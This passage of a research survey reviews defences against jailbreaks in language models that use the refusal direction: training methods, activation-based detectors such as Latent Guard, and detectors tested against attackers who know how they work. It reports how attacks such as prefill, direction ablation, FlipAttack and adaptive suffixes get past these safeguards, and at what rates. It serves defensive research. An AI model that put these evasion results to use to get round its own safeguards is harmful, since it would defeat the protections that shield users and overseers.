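The directions on the list may overlap, and removing them one after another could leave part of an earlier one in place. Coalson and Hong therefore compute a set of perpendicular vectors that covers the same space. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the activation becomes

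$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x .$$

On Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions from the trained model raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that removed just the newest direction in each round, ablating all ten raised it to 97%. Both versions had several directions that could cause refusal when added to harmless requests. But the variant let the model keep using the earlier directions during training, so the model never had to learn to refuse without them.

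The method trains the model to refuse with the listed directions removed, which makes the 1% figure less impressive. A harder test is to find a new refusal direction in the finished model and ablate it. Ablating a difference-in-means direction produced no harmful answers, but ablating one found by optimisation produced them for 17.0% of requests.

The ten directions also provide fewer than ten working safeguards, because only the first five were noticeably active on harmful requests. The other five stayed close to zero on every kind of prompt. Jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity with the first five by 10% to 58%. Suffixes reduced it only slightly for all five, whereas PAIR and AutoDAN had a much stronger effect on the first two than on the next three. Some refusal signal therefore remained under every attack, as Coalson and Hong intended.

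The method protected much less consistently against prefill attacks. Across five models and several prefill lengths, it reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% for the two Gemma models and Qwen 2.5 14B, but still between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama 3, even though other jailbreaks almost never worked on that model.

### Did these defences need a refusal direction?

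Coalson and Hong provide the broadest comparison between defences that use a refusal direction and those that do not. They tested six attacks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. If an attack adapts its prompts to the model, they reran it on each defended version.

| Training | Uses a refusal direction | Jailbreaks | Direct ablation | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
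| None | – | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% |
| Fail-closed | Yes | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% |
| DeepRefusal | Yes | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% |
| LAT | No | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% |
| CAT | No | 4.5% | 5.5% | 46.4% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | No | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% |

(The third and fourth columns give attack success rates. All figures are averages across models, and the ablation results cover four of the five.)

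A strong defence clearly does not need to use a refusal direction. LAT did better than DeepRefusal against jailbreaks, and its difference from fail-closed training was not statistically significant. More surprisingly, CAT made models more resistant to ablation than DeepRefusal did, even though CAT never identifies a refusal direction and DeepRefusal trains against ablation directly. Searching for harmful disturbances can evidently teach a model to refuse in ways that do not depend on one direction.

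Fail-closed training stands out most for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Some of this advantage probably comes from its training data, which included 200 XSTest requests that were not used in the test. When Yu and colleagues included XSTest requests in CAT's training data, the resulting Llama 3 answered 96.6% of the held-out requests. The CAT version of the same model in Coalson and Hong's comparison answered only 18.0%. The studies also judged refusals differently, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of harmless training examples can matter more than the choice of defence. Coalson and Hong tested each model on only 50 XSTest requests and counted refusals by matching phrases, which can miss indirect refusals.

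Their choice of which version to test may also have helped. Training produced one version of each model per round, and they picked the one that best resisted a small set of jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks used five of the six attack types in the main comparison, though with different requests.

ReFAT is missing from the table because it has no official code and Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce its published results. On a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, DeepRefusal blocked more jailbreaks than fail-closed training: 0.7% succeeded, compared with 1.9%. But the model answered only 38% of harmless XSTest requests after DeepRefusal, compared with 100% after fail-closed training.

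The direction was more useful for diagnosing why a defence had failed. FlipAttack scrambles the words of a request and asks the model to recover them. It succeeded on 82.0% of requests in Gemma 2 9B, and refusal training with harmful openings did not lower this rate. Coalson and Hong found that the attack reduced activation along the trained model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction during the reply cut the success rate to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%, so a general disturbance does not explain the drop. Coalson and Hong did not check whether restoring the direction also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

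### Reading harm instead of refusal

A detector checks a prompt before the model answers and leaves the model unchanged. The refusal direction alone is poorly suited to this, because a successful jailbreak can produce about the same activation along it as a harmless request. A detector needs a signal that still distinguishes jailbreaks from harmless requests when activation along the refusal direction falls.

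Zhao and colleagues used harmfulness as that signal. Their detector, Latent Guard, flags any request with a positive harm score. It uses the same score as their analysis of jailbreaks, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests as reference examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters.

| Prompts that the detector should classify | Llama 2 7B: Latent Guard | Llama 2 7B: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3 8B: Latent Guard | Llama 3 8B: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2 7B: Latent Guard | Qwen2 7B: Llama Guard 3 |
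|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 100% | 100% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Persuasion attacks | 41.6% | 0% | 65.0% | 6.8% | 75.0% | 17.8% |
| Role-play and other templates | 100% | 76.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100% | 84.4% | 78.5% | 50.0% | 91.6% | 50.0% |

(Share classified correctly. The jailbreaks are ones that had succeeded on the model in question, so each model has its own set.)

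Latent Guard was much better than Llama Guard 3 at detecting persuasion attacks on all three models, but much worse at detecting templates on Qwen2. It also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so a developer could use it to correct some refusals as well as block attacks. Zhao and colleagues did not test harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, which a detector might flag because of the template alone.

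Running Latent Guard adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the necessary activations when it processes the prompt. Fine-tuning the model to comply also had almost no effect on Latent Guard. However, it can fail on prompts unlike its reference examples. Zhao and colleagues improved its accuracy by adding harmful requests that the model had answered or that came from another test set.

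Latent Guard came from a criticism of the original suppression account. It can work only if the model still represents some harmful requests as harmful after a jailbreak, because that representation is what it detects.

### Attackers who know the detector

A detector that stops existing jailbreaks may still fail once attackers know how it works. JBShield, a detector that uses directions for harmful content and for jailbreaks, blocked every suffix in some earlier tests, but *Revisiting JBShield* found that it often failed against informed attackers.

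The paper proposes a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures the cosine similarity with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. Ordinary harmful and harmless prompts each produce a characteristic pattern across these numbers, while suffixes tend to produce a pattern that matches neither. The detector measures how far a prompt's pattern $z$ is from a normal one with the Mahalanobis distance,

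$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average pattern and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers usually vary together. Suppose that two readings normally rise and fall together. A prompt with one high reading and one low reading is then far from normal, even if each reading would be unremarkable on its own.

The detector separated the suffixes that had defeated JBShield from other prompts with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needed only ordinary harmful and harmless prompts for calibration, not examples of jailbreaks. When attackers had full knowledge of the new detector, their strongest attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

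*Revisiting JBShield* suggests that the detector is hard to evade because an attacker has to lower the refusal signal while keeping the pattern of a harmless prompt. These aims do not obviously conflict, since harmless prompts also have low refusal activation. The 7% success rate suggests that suffixes rarely imitate harmless prompts closely enough across several layers and tokens at once. A different kind of jailbreak might do better, but the paper studies only suffix attacks.

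This detector depends more directly on the suppression account than the other defences here. It looks for traces of suppression, so it should miss attacks, such as prefill attacks, that succeed without disturbing the refusal direction before the reply begins. By contrast, Chen and colleagues added a single refusal to the end of many-shot prompts, a defence that works without reading activations, even in commercial models.

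None of the studies of ReFAT, DeepRefusal, fail-closed training or these detectors tested them in a commercial assistant, where most requests are harmless and even a low rate of false alarms causes problems. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are jailbreaks, and a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of harmless requests. It would catch 99 jailbreaks and flag 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A developer could use such a detector to decide which requests need a slower, more accurate check, but not to block every request it flags.
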